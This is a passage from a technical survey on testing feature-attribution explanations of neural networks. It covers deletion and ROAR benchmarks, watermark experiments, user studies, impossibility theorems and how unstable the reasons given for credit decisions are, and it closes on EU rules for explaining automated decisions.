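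When two methods disagree, some researchers recommend first checking that both explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing their value functions and baselines and ruling out approximation errors. They argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods make the same choices, and that it otherwise reflects their different choices.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values use different paths, but with the same baseline they always agree if the model simply adds up separate effects of its features. Their disagreement over the left and right shoes therefore shows that the two features interact.

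The survey includes a one-paragraph sample report for a credit model. The report describes the baseline as 1,000 applicants from the training data and warns that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated, so the Shapley values may understate their joint effect.

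## How can an explanation be tested when the right answer is unknown?

Even a complete report of the baseline, the path and the other choices does not show whether a map is right. We also can't check the map against the truth, because we don't know which features matter to the network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we did know, we would not need an explanation method.

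Suppose a network labels a photograph "husky" and an explanation map highlights the snow around the dog. The map may be right, and the network may be at fault for using the snow. Or the method that produced the map may highlight bright areas whatever the network does. We could test this by painting the snow grey and checking whether the label changes. But the network was not trained on huskies surrounded by grey blots, so the blot itself might change the label even if the network hadn't used the snow.

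### Deletion and insertion

Earlier sections cited scores from deletion and insertion tests, which remove or add the top-ranked pixels. As an example, we divide a photograph into four regions. With every region greyed out, the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.1. Showing the face adds 0.5, the body 0.2, the ball 0.1 and the grass nothing, so the whole picture gets 0.9. Map A ranks the regions in that order, and map B in reverse.

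For deletion, we start with the whole picture, grey out the regions one at a time from the top of the ranking, and record the probability after each step. For insertion, we start with the fully grey picture and reveal the regions in the same order. The last column gives the area under each probability curve, which is its average height.

| Regions changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
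| Deletion, map A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Deletion, map B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, map A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, map B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.30 |

A good map has a small deletion area and a large insertion area, so map A does better on both tests. In real photographs the regions interact, so the two tests can rank maps differently. If a picture contains two dogs, revealing one may be enough for the network to answer "dog", while hiding one barely changes the output.

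Both tests compare the map with the network's own outputs, so they measure faithfulness, but only for this kind of edit. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) note in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that the colour that replaces the deleted pixels favours methods that use the same colour as their baseline. According to Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, results can also differ from class to class, and different versions of the test can give conflicting results. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

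A method can also search directly for a ranking that scores well. In one example from Gu and colleagues, choosing the first few regions jointly instead of one at a time raised the insertion area from 0.772 to 0.889. The search may well have found better evidence, but the insertion score is no longer an independent check on that evidence.

### Pictures the network has never seen

The most serious objection to deletion is that the edited pictures look like nothing in the training data. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs edited in the same way reached 63.53%. So most of the useful information was still there, and the original network failed mainly because the pictures were unfamiliar. A steep deletion curve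 may therefore show only that the edited pictures are unfamiliar to the network.

In ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), a test by Hooker and colleagues, the experimenter computes a map of pixel importance for every training and test picture, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network on the altered pictures and measures its accuracy. The better a method finds the informative pixels, the further the accuracy should fall. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods and variants on three collections of photographs. They removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each combination. As controls, they used a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which depends on the network.

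The table shows the accuracy, in percent, after removing the top 90% of pixels. Lower accuracy is better. The last three methods average or compare the gradients of 15 noisy copies of each picture.

| Ranking | Birdsnap (bird species) | Food 101 (dishes) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Raw gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 |
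| Integrated Gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 |

Removing the pixels that the basic methods ranked highest did less damage than removing random ones. The exception was guided backpropagation, which did slightly better than random on both collections when only 10% of the pixels were removed. Part of the reason is that strong evidence *against* a class has a negative value, so these rankings put it at the bottom and it was not removed. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values before ranking the pixels, so that only their size counted, the basic methods did slightly better than random.

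SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy gradient before averaging. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why this method and VarGrad did so much better than the rest, but they noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image.

### What ROAR rewards

ROAR's result can depend on whether the removed pixels are scattered or grouped together. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels at random from photographs of birds. A retrained network reached 70.99% accuracy after they removed half the pixels one by one, but only 28.15% after they removed half the picture as a single rectangle. By ROAR's standard, the rectangle is therefore a far better explanation, even though neither method used any information from a network.

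They then blurred the maps from several methods before running ROAR. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, but it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later test designed to fix other problems with ROAR. Across methods, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already suggested that smoothness might explain Grad-CAM's good ROAR results. The paper's own method did about as well as Grad-CAM after its maps were smoothed.

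In defence of ROAR, blurring a map can improve its ranking without adding information, just as averaging several noisy measurements can give a better estimate than any one of them. But this defence does not apply to the random rectangle, so much of the large lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may come from the shape of what they remove. Song and colleagues would keep ROAR but recommend reporting how smooth each map is alongside its score.

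The other weakness is that ROAR tests a new network, not the one that needs explaining. Hooker and colleagues illustrate their test with an artificial task in which only 4 of 16 features carry information about the label. They rank the 12 useless features first. When features are deleted in that order without retraining, accuracy drops early, but under ROAR it doesn't drop until those 12 are gone. They count this as a success for ROAR because the ranking was as bad as possible.

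But the original model did use the 12 features. All 16 features contain the same strong noise in different amounts, and the best linear fit uses the useless features to subtract it. In a smaller example, x₁ is a signal plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone. A model that computes x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal. It fails without x₂, even though x₂ alone doesn't help predict the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Deletion correctly detected that the model relied on suppressors, whereas the retrained model removed the noise another way. ROAR measures how much information about the label is left in the data, which can differ from what a particular network used.

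### Planting the evidence

Experimenters can also build the right answer into the data. They decide which part of the input carries the information about the label, train a network, and measure how much of the map falls on that part. Kim and colleagues did this with random patches, and Yona and Greenfeld with paired photographs, as earlier sections describe. Baer and colleagues warn that experimenters usually assume an accurate network must rely on the chosen part, when it may rely on something else in the input. Experimenters should therefore change the chosen part and check that the network's performance changes too.

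In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used the attribution method LRP on a classifier that told horses from cars, and the maps highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was unevenly distributed between the two classes, so the classifier could use it as a shortcut. This well-known result resembles an accidental planted-evidence test. Many researchers concluded that attribution maps reveal what a model has learned, but nobody had checked whether the maps would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not used it.

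Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) supplied this control in *Feature salience – not task-informativeness – drives machine learning model explanations*. They took 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and trained networks to tell them apart in three settings:

- With an informative watermark, a translucent logo appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- With an uninformative watermark, it appeared on half of each.
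- In the third setting, the training pictures had no watermark.

The experiment used a small network with three convolutional layers, with 25 copies trained per setting. The networks trained with the informative watermark relied on it. Their area under the curve was 92.3% when the test pictures followed the same pattern, but 79.0% when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

Clark and colleagues then put the watermark on every test picture and computed maps with five methods: DeconvNet, Integrated Gradients, two versions of LRP, and Gradient SHAP, a randomised variant of Integrated Gradients. They ignored the signs of the attributions and divided the average importance of a watermark pixel by the average importance of all pixels in the picture. A value of 2 means watermark pixels were, on average, twice as important as pixels in the whole picture. The table gives the results for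 cats.

| Watermark in training | DeconvNet | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 1.38 | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Uninformative | 1.36 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| None | 1.82 | 2.44 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 3.18 |

Without the watermark, the same area of the same pictures scored between 0.99 and 1.24. Clark and colleagues put the watermark's relative importance at about 2, but this is a loose summary, since the averages for cats and dogs range from 1.21 to 3.18. An edge detector scored 1.79 on the cats.

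The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these values, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied. In a second experiment, with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, the researchers made some pictures lighter and others darker. Every method except DeconvNet gave lightness more importance in lighter pictures, whether or not lightness had been a clue to the class in training.

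### How far the watermark result reaches

Clark and colleagues conclude that visual salience (how much a structure stands out) drove the maps, largely independently of the network. They show convincingly that anyone looking for shortcuts cannot take a highlighted watermark as evidence that the network used it as a clue to the class. A simple comparison of test performance with and without the informative pattern provided that evidence.

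The broader claim that the maps hardly depend on the network is too strong. Networks trained without watermarks gave clearly different maps from those trained with uninformative ones, and this difference explained 10% to 33% of the variation. The networks that had never seen a watermark also responded to it, with their area under the curve falling from 89.8% to 87.1% when half the test pictures had one. A faithful map should highlight a feature that affects the output, even if that feature is not a useful clue.

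The networks trained with the uninformative watermark are the stronger evidence for the researchers' view. Their performance hardly changed when watermarks appeared, yet the maps still assigned the watermark well over its share of importance. Part of this may be suppression, if the network learned to subtract the logo from the fur underneath. The positive and negative contributions would then cancel in the score, but not once the researchers took absolute values. They reject suppression as the main cause because the watermark's importance was even higher in networks trained without watermarks. That comparison doesn't settle the question, since an unfamiliar watermark has effects of its own. Adding up the signed contributions within the logo would have been a better test.

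Another of their experiments reversed the colour code, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The pictures looked the same and the networks did equally well. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now assigned *less* importance to an area when it contained the watermark, as did Integrated Gradients in two of the three training settings. DeconvNet and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra importance.

For Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, the choice of baseline, a familiar problem, can explain much of this apparent preference for striking objects. The researchers used the default baseline of zeros, which is a black picture under the usual code and a white one under the reversed code. A bright watermark is therefore far from the baseline under the usual code but close to it under the reversed code.

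The study tests five methods on one small type of network and leaves out the raw gradient and Grad-CAM. Other work, such as Yona and Greenfeld's test with paired photographs, shows that maps can reflect what a network has learned. In response to such successes in general, Clark and colleagues argue that the informative parts of a picture often stand out anyway, as a brain lesion does on a scan. They suggest planting evidence that blends into the background.

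### Agreement with expectation

Some tests don't check the explanation against the network. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), people marked the regions of paintings they considered relevant to a label such as "convex mirror" or "Virgin Mary". They then ranked seven heatmaps by how well these matched the marked regions. This ranking measures how well the heatmaps agree with human expectations, not whether they are faithful to the network.

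Checking whether a map falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object has the same limitation because, as Colin and colleagues point out, classifiers often don't use the features a person would. Deletion and insertion do test faithfulness, and so do planted-evidence tests in which the experimenter has confirmed what the network uses. The randomisation tests described earlier check only the minimum requirement that a map depend on the weights.

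### Can people predict the network?

A faithful explanation is still of little use if nobody can learn from it. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) distinguishes three things a user study can measure: how accurately people predict when working with the model, how well they understand its patterns, and whether they can find where it makes large errors.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna et al., 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Attribution maps often improved clinicians' opinions of the system, but the effect on their decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations that used examples or familiar concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and objective measures.

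Baer and colleagues tested how much an explanation's accuracy matters to its reader. They showed 200 people curves overlaid with a heatmap. Each curve contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) at a random position, among other ups and downs of similar size. The heatmap was supposed to mark the stretch that determined the class. For some participants it overlapped fully with that stretch, and for others it was shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% overlapped. After 20 practice curves with feedback, the participants predicted a simulated AI's answers for 20 more curves, still with the heatmap but without feedback, and guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

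| Overlap with the decisive stretch | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The difference in results between 100% and 85% faithfulness could be due to chance, so it is unclear whether a modest gain in faithfulness helps users. At 70% and below, people did little better than guessing. Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, and many of the others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. Asking users whether an explanation helped is a poor test, because 40% and 37% of participants at the two lowest faithfulness levels still agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether the bad ones were useless or misleading.

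One reason for failure is that people read the heatmap and overlook the data. In Baer and colleagues' study, 23 of the 200 participants described only the highlighted areas when asked what the AI used. In *CoAX* (2026), a study of 20 students working with tables of wine measurements, some students who saw importance scores learned patterns in the scores and ignored the measurements. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* is a clinical study of software that recognises genetic syndromes from faces. Its participants did not seem to distinguish between saliency maps and a second kind of explanation, and used the two names interchangeably.

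Colin and colleagues ran a study with 1,150 participants. People saw pictures with a classifier's answers and, in most groups, an attribution map. They then predicted the classifier's answers for new pictures without a map, because a map might give the answer away. One control group saw no explanations, and another saw maps of whatever was visually striking, computed without the classifier. In the first of three tasks, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it sorted leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. In the third, it had misclassified half of a set of ImageNet pictures.

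The table shows each group's accuracy divided by that of the group without explanations, averaged over three rounds. A value of 1.34 means the group was 34% more accurate.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visually striking areas (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Raw gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
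| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

With about 30 people per group, small differences mean little, but Grad-CAM had a large effect on the husky task, raising accuracy in the last round from 62.9% to 84.1%. The control maps of striking areas did not help, which is evidence that the benefit of attribution maps is not purely visual. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) concludes from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none, although this held for only two of the three tasks.

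Colin and colleagues tested faithfulness scores and found that none predicted which maps would help people. On the ImageNet pictures, where users most needed to understand the classifier's mistakes, no method helped them more than having no map. The researchers suspect that a map shows people where to look, but not what the classifier detected there.

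## What can a user conclude from one explanation?

A bank's network gives a loan applicant a score of 50, which is too low for approval, and the bank sends her a list of attributions. It shows that her income of £30,000 added 10 points to her score. She might conclude that a pay rise would increase her score, but this can be wrong even if she reads the list correctly.

Suppose the bank's baseline is an applicant who earns £20,000 and is otherwise identical. The table shows how the score depends on income in two possible models.

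| Income | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 (baseline) | 40 | 40 |
| £25,000 | 45 | 60 |
| £30,000 (applicant) | 50 | 50 |
| £35,000 | 55 | 40 |

Both models score the applicant 10 points higher than the baseline. The two people differ only in income, so a complete method, whose contributions add up to the difference in score, has to attribute all 10 points to income. But earning £5,000 more would raise her score by 5 points under model A and lower it by 10 under model B. The attribution therefore doesn't help her with recourse, the researchers' term for what a person can change to get a better decision.

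The bank could rule out model B by building a network whose score never falls as income rises. If it told her about this constraint, she would know that a pay rise can't lower her score, with or without the attribution.

### A test that attributions cannot pass

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem is general. They treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. Near the applicant's income, the score either rises or falls as income increases. The user sees only the attributions and has to say which, using any rule, including a random one. Let p be her probability of answering "rises" when the score rises, and q her probability of answering "falls" when it falls, each for the model on which her rule does worst. If she ignores the attributions, p + q = 1. For example, flipping a coin makes both one half, and always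 answering "rises" makes p 1 and q 0.

Under the theorem, p + q is at most 1 for any attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that when a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its effect were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both conditions. The result also holds for other pairs of behaviours, such as "income matters" and "income makes no difference".

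The first assumption is that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. A black image or a sample of training data nearly always meets this baseline condition. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in the specified way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions. Linear models can't, and for them the attributions do reveal the behaviour.

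The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but have the same attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues illustrate it with a single feature at x = 0.1, a baseline spread evenly from −1 to 1, and a user who asks about values between −0.1 and 0.3. Their curves are smooth, but this version uses straight lines to simplify the arithmetic. The first model is x − 0.1 within the user's range, so it rises and equals 0 at the input. It is flat at −0.2 to the left of the range and continues with a slope of b to the right.

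With one feature, completeness makes the attribution equal to the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. The left part adds −0.2 × 0.9 = −0.18 to the total, the middle part cancels out, and the right part adds 0.14 + 0.245b. Dividing this total by the length, 2, gives an average of −0.02 + 0.1225b, so the attribution is 0.02 − 0.1225b. We can give it any value by choosing b; for example, b = −8 makes it 1.

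Turning the middle and left parts upside down makes the model fall near the input. A slope of about −8.33 on the right again gives an attribution of 1. The user sees the same attribution and the same output at the input for the rising and falling models, so she answers "rises" with the same probability for both, and p + q can't exceed 1. With more features, the models can be chosen not to depend on the others, and their full lists of attributions are still the same.

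Han and colleagues proved that every linear explanation fails in some neighbourhood, though it might be far from the input. Bilodeau and colleagues later showed that complete and linear methods can fail even in the neighbourhood the user asked about.

### How often does it go wrong?

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that attributions usually mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also look at averages over simple models, such as ax² − x at the input x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline values have an average of 0 and an average square of 0.6, the attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time. The general result is that the signs differ between 25% and 50% of the time, but the proof relies on an unstated assumption that the baseline values average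 zero. In the same example with the baseline fixed at 0.8, the signs differ only about 2% of the time.

They also trained ordinary networks on eight standard data sets, five of them tables (wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone) and three of them collections of small images. For each data set, they trained ten networks and picked 20 test cases. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output was higher on average after increases or after decreases. A simulated user predicted "higher after increases" if the feature's attribution exceeded a threshold. In a second task, the user had to identify the features that strongly affect the output, as someone might when checking whether a network uses a watermark on an X-ray.

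With SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the simulated user did little better than chance in almost every experiment. It did much better with the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME on some of the tabular datasets. On the images, where each feature was a single pixel, it was close to chance with every method.

Part of the failure in the first task comes from how the simulated user reads the numbers. A feature below its baseline can have a negative contribution even if its slope is positive. In a linear model, a careful reader could recover the weight by dividing the contribution by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline, but the simulated user looked only at the contribution. This probably explains why Integrated Gradients generally did worse when the baseline was each feature's average, which has values on both sides, than when it was each feature's minimum. But the theorem covers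 every way of reading the attributions, so careful reading doesn't help in the worst case.

A user may also wrongly conclude that a feature with a contribution of zero has no effect. In a 2021 study of cancer trials, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results. Bilodeau and colleagues use this as their main example of an unsafe inference. Their theorem does not strictly apply here, because it needs a feature with many possible values and a rule is either in force or not, but the inference is still unsafe. Suppose the outcome is 1 if exactly one of two rules is in force and 0 otherwise. When both are in force, each has a Shapley value of zero, because its effect is +1 if it is added first and −1 if it is added second. Yet dropping either rule would change the outcome from 0 to 1.

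### Rerunning the model

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define exactly what they want to know and then query the model. To find out whether £5,000 more would help the applicant, the bank can enter £35,000 and run the network once, without computing an attribution.

A question about a whole range takes more runs. If the bank knows that the score can't change by more than 1 point per £1,000, it can check the score every £2,000. Between two neighbouring checks, the score can't rise more than 1 point above the higher result or fall more than 1 point below the lower one. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten watermark pixels and a model whose output never changes faster than its input. About 20,000 runs would be enough to detect, with a probability of over 90%, whether changing the pixels by 5% can shift the output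 by more than 1%.

The queries have to be realistic. If the application form also includes the ratio of debt to income, changing only the income describes a person who can't exist. The applicant usually can't run the network herself, so she depends on the bank to run the queries for her.

A better attribution method would not remove the need for queries. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven that attributions which change continuously with the input must fail to provide recourse for some inputs. Suppose a bank offers a subsidised loan to people who earn less than £20,000 and an ordinary one to people who earn more than £40,000. For people who earn between those amounts, the shortest way to a loan switches from earning less to earning more at £30,000. An attribution that is negative at £29,000, positive at £31,000 and changes continuously in between must be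 zero at some income, where it doesn't show the applicant which way to change their income to get a loan.

### Does the explanation rule anything out?

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether an attribution can answer one chosen question. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (latest version 30 November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues ask a less demanding question: whether an explanation reveals anything at all about the model's outputs for other inputs.

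The user's background knowledge is a class of functions to which the model belongs. The prediction for her own input rules out some of these functions, and the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is informative if, for a random sample of other inputs, there is some chance that it rules out a combination of outputs that the prediction left possible. Otherwise, it is uninformative.

If our applicant knows that the score is a straight-line function of income, the gradient is highly informative. Many lines pass through 50 points at £30,000, but only one has a slope of 1 point per £1,000. But the gradient is uninformative if she knows only that the function is differentiable. To prove this, take any function she considered possible before seeing the gradient, and any finite set of other applicants. With probability 1, none of them has exactly her data, so some small region around her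 contains none of them. Inside that region, we can replace the function with one that has the reported gradient, and join the two smoothly. The new function agrees with everything the bank told her and gives the other applicants the same scores as before.

A limit on the slope doesn't change this. Suppose she knows that the score never changes by more than 1.2 points per £1,000, and the bank correctly reports a slope of −1. We start from a line that rises by 1 point per £1,000. We make it fall at that rate within 10 pence of her income, £30,000, and rise at 1.1 points per £1,000 on both sides of that stretch, so that it rejoins the original line £2.10 from her income in each direction. With its corners rounded off, this function stays within the limit. Its slope at her income is −1, but a pay rise of £3 or more would raise her score.

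(The paper's own proof for limited slopes uses a sine wave for the dip. That breaks the limit, because a wave that turns a slope of 1 into −1 at one point turns it into 3 half a cycle later. A short dip with a slow recovery repairs the proof.)

The gradient becomes informative once the slope can't change too fast. If the slope is s at the input and changes by at most β per unit, then moving the feature by h changes the output by an amount between

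sh − (β/2)h² and sh + (β/2)h²

Suppose the applicant's slope is +1 point per £1,000 and can change by at most 0.1 for each further £1,000. A rise of £5,000 then adds between 3.75 and 6.25 points, and any rise of less than £20,000 is certain to help. The bank only needs to report a distance around her input within which this limit holds, not guarantee it for the whole network.

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other kinds of explanation, listed in the table. A tree's depth is the largest number of yes-or-no questions on any path through it.

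| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with limited slopes | Functions whose slopes are limited and change at a limited rate |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | Decision trees of any depth |
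| Some input with a different decision | Continuous functions, trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| The nearest input with a different decision | – | Continuous functions, trees of any depth |

The nearest counterfactual is informative because every input closer to the original must get the same decision as the original. But practical programs search for a close counterfactual without guaranteeing that it's the closest, so their results usually belong in the row above. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them.

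"Uninformative" is a harsh word for some of these cases. If the bank tells the applicant that she would have received the loan with an income of £45,000, she learns a true fact about the model, which may be the one she needs. The explanation still counts as uninformative under the definition, because a random sample of other applicants will never include that exact point. The definition is also based only on what an explanation excludes with certainty. A dip £4.20 wide is possible, but someone with experience of credit models might reasonably think it unlikely. Günther and colleagues leave such arguments from probability to future work. The label "informative" is also weak praise, because an explanation qualifies by excluding a single possibility in a tiny neighbourhood.

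### How small is a small change?

The two papers seem to contradict each other about the gradient. Bilodeau and colleagues state in a proposition that the gradient always detects whether a model reacts to sufficiently small changes, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail to do. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient may provide no information about any other input.

Both are right about a single model, because "sufficiently small" depends on the model. For the function with the dip, the gradient of −1 correctly predicts the effect of earning 5 pence more. For a straight line with the same gradient, it would correctly predict the effect of earning £5,000 more, so the user can't tell from the gradient which situation she is in. The proposition is worded as if one distance worked for all models, but in the proof the distance depends on the model. A single distance works only if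 there is a limit on how fast the slopes change, which is the condition Günther and colleagues identify.

For a ReLU network, the bank can calculate how far the gradient holds, because the local linear model is exact throughout the activation region. In the toy network from the first section, the score at the input (1, 1) is 3 and the gradient is (6, −3). The active unit receives 1, which falls by 2 when x₁ decreases by 1, so the unit switches off at x₁ = 0.5. The other unit switches on at x₁ = 3, as mentioned earlier. The bank could report that the score changes by exactly 6 for each change of 1 in x₁, as long as x₁ stays between 0.5 and 3. Unlike the gradient alone, that statement supports firm conclusions about other inputs.

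In larger networks the range may be very short. In the credit-risk network of Sudjianto and colleagues, almost every applicant had her own activation region. The bank can then follow the score from region to region along the line from £30,000 to £45,000 and report the whole curve. The curve is exact, and this method is manageable for one feature at a time. It can't be done for all combinations of 35 features, so somebody still has to decide which changes matter to the applicant.

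### Equally good models with different reasons

A guarantee of this kind applies only to one network. If the bank trains a second network on the same data, the second may make the same decisions for different reasons. Suppose that, among past customers, salary and monthly bank deposits were almost always equal. One network might use only the salary and the other only the deposits. They would agree about nearly everyone, but an applicant who increased her deposits while her salary stayed the same would benefit only under the network that uses deposits.

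Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, build on this observation to prove that no ranking of features by average importance can be faithful, stable and complete if retraining can change which feature a model relies on more. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts the feature with the larger attribution first, stable if it stays the same after retraining, and complete if it ranks every pair of features. (This sense of "complete" is unrelated to contributions adding up.) Suppose one model relies more on salary and a retrained one relies more on deposits. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say salary. If it's also stable, it puts salary first for the second model too, so it isn't faithful to that model.

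The proof takes only a few lines, but it is harder to establish how often retrained models disagree in practice. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 decision-tree models on measurements of breast tumours. Two measures of size, with a correlation of 0.98, swapped ranks in 48% of the comparisons between models. They also trained 20 small neural networks, and 87% of feature pairs swapped ranks more than a tenth of the time. When they explained one fixed network 20 times, only 11% of pairs were that unstable, so random error in KernelSHAP was not the main cause. The figures are probably somewhat too high, because each model also had its own training and test data. With a fixed test set, the share of unstable pairs for the tree models fell from 37% to 23%.

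These rankings are averages over many cases. Caraker and colleagues argue that explanations of single decisions are probably at least as unstable, and a simulation of lending supports them. American lenders have to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The researchers generated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the top reason depended on the model. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, which an applicant might not consider very different. The simulation shows what can happen when a form splits income into overlapping parts, but not how often it happens at real banks.

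One proposed remedy is to average SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and report correlated features as tied. In the simulation, this gave every applicant a stable top reason. But the averaged explanation describes a group of models, and only one of them made the decision to reject her. Retraining is more useful as a check on that model's explanation. If the top reason survives retraining, it probably reflects a pattern in the data. Otherwise, it may be an accident of how the network was trained.

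(Caraker and colleagues summarise the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist. That is a mistake, since Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem limits what users can infer from such methods.)

### Explanations made to order

If many models are equally accurate, a lender that doesn't want to reveal its reasons can pick one whose explanations look harmless. It can also change a model so that the explanations look more harmless but the decisions stay the same. Such a change is possible because methods such as SHAP and LIME run the model on inputs that never occur in practice, like an applicant with a high salary and no deposits. The model's outputs for these inputs affect the explanation but no real decision.

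Günther and colleagues consider a simple case, step functions of two features that are always equal in the real data. They prove that a user then can't learn anything from SHAP values about the outputs for real people, because changing the function only where the two features differ can produce any permitted SHAP values. The paper also cites experiments in which researchers fooled LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, and work on how hard it is to audit explanations afterwards.

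A counterfactual is easier to check than a list of contributions, because an auditor can run the model on the stated input and see whether the decision changes. This test can show that the counterfactual is true, but not that it describes the easiest change. A lender could tell one applicant about a small change that would be enough and another only about a large one, and both statements would pass the test.

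### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. It also entitles those people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A lender can't avoid these rules by buying its scores from an agency. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that uses it "draws strongly" on it.

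The leading case on what counts as meaningful information, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), began with a mobile phone contract for €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). An operator in Austria refused the contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer wanted to know why. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that a company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision.

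The company doesn't have to hand over its algorithm, and a complex formula would not be enough. The judgment suggests that it may be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

Under a separate right in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, people significantly harmed by a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers only certain high-risk systems, and only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Assessing loan applications is one of the high-risk uses (Euronews, 2025).

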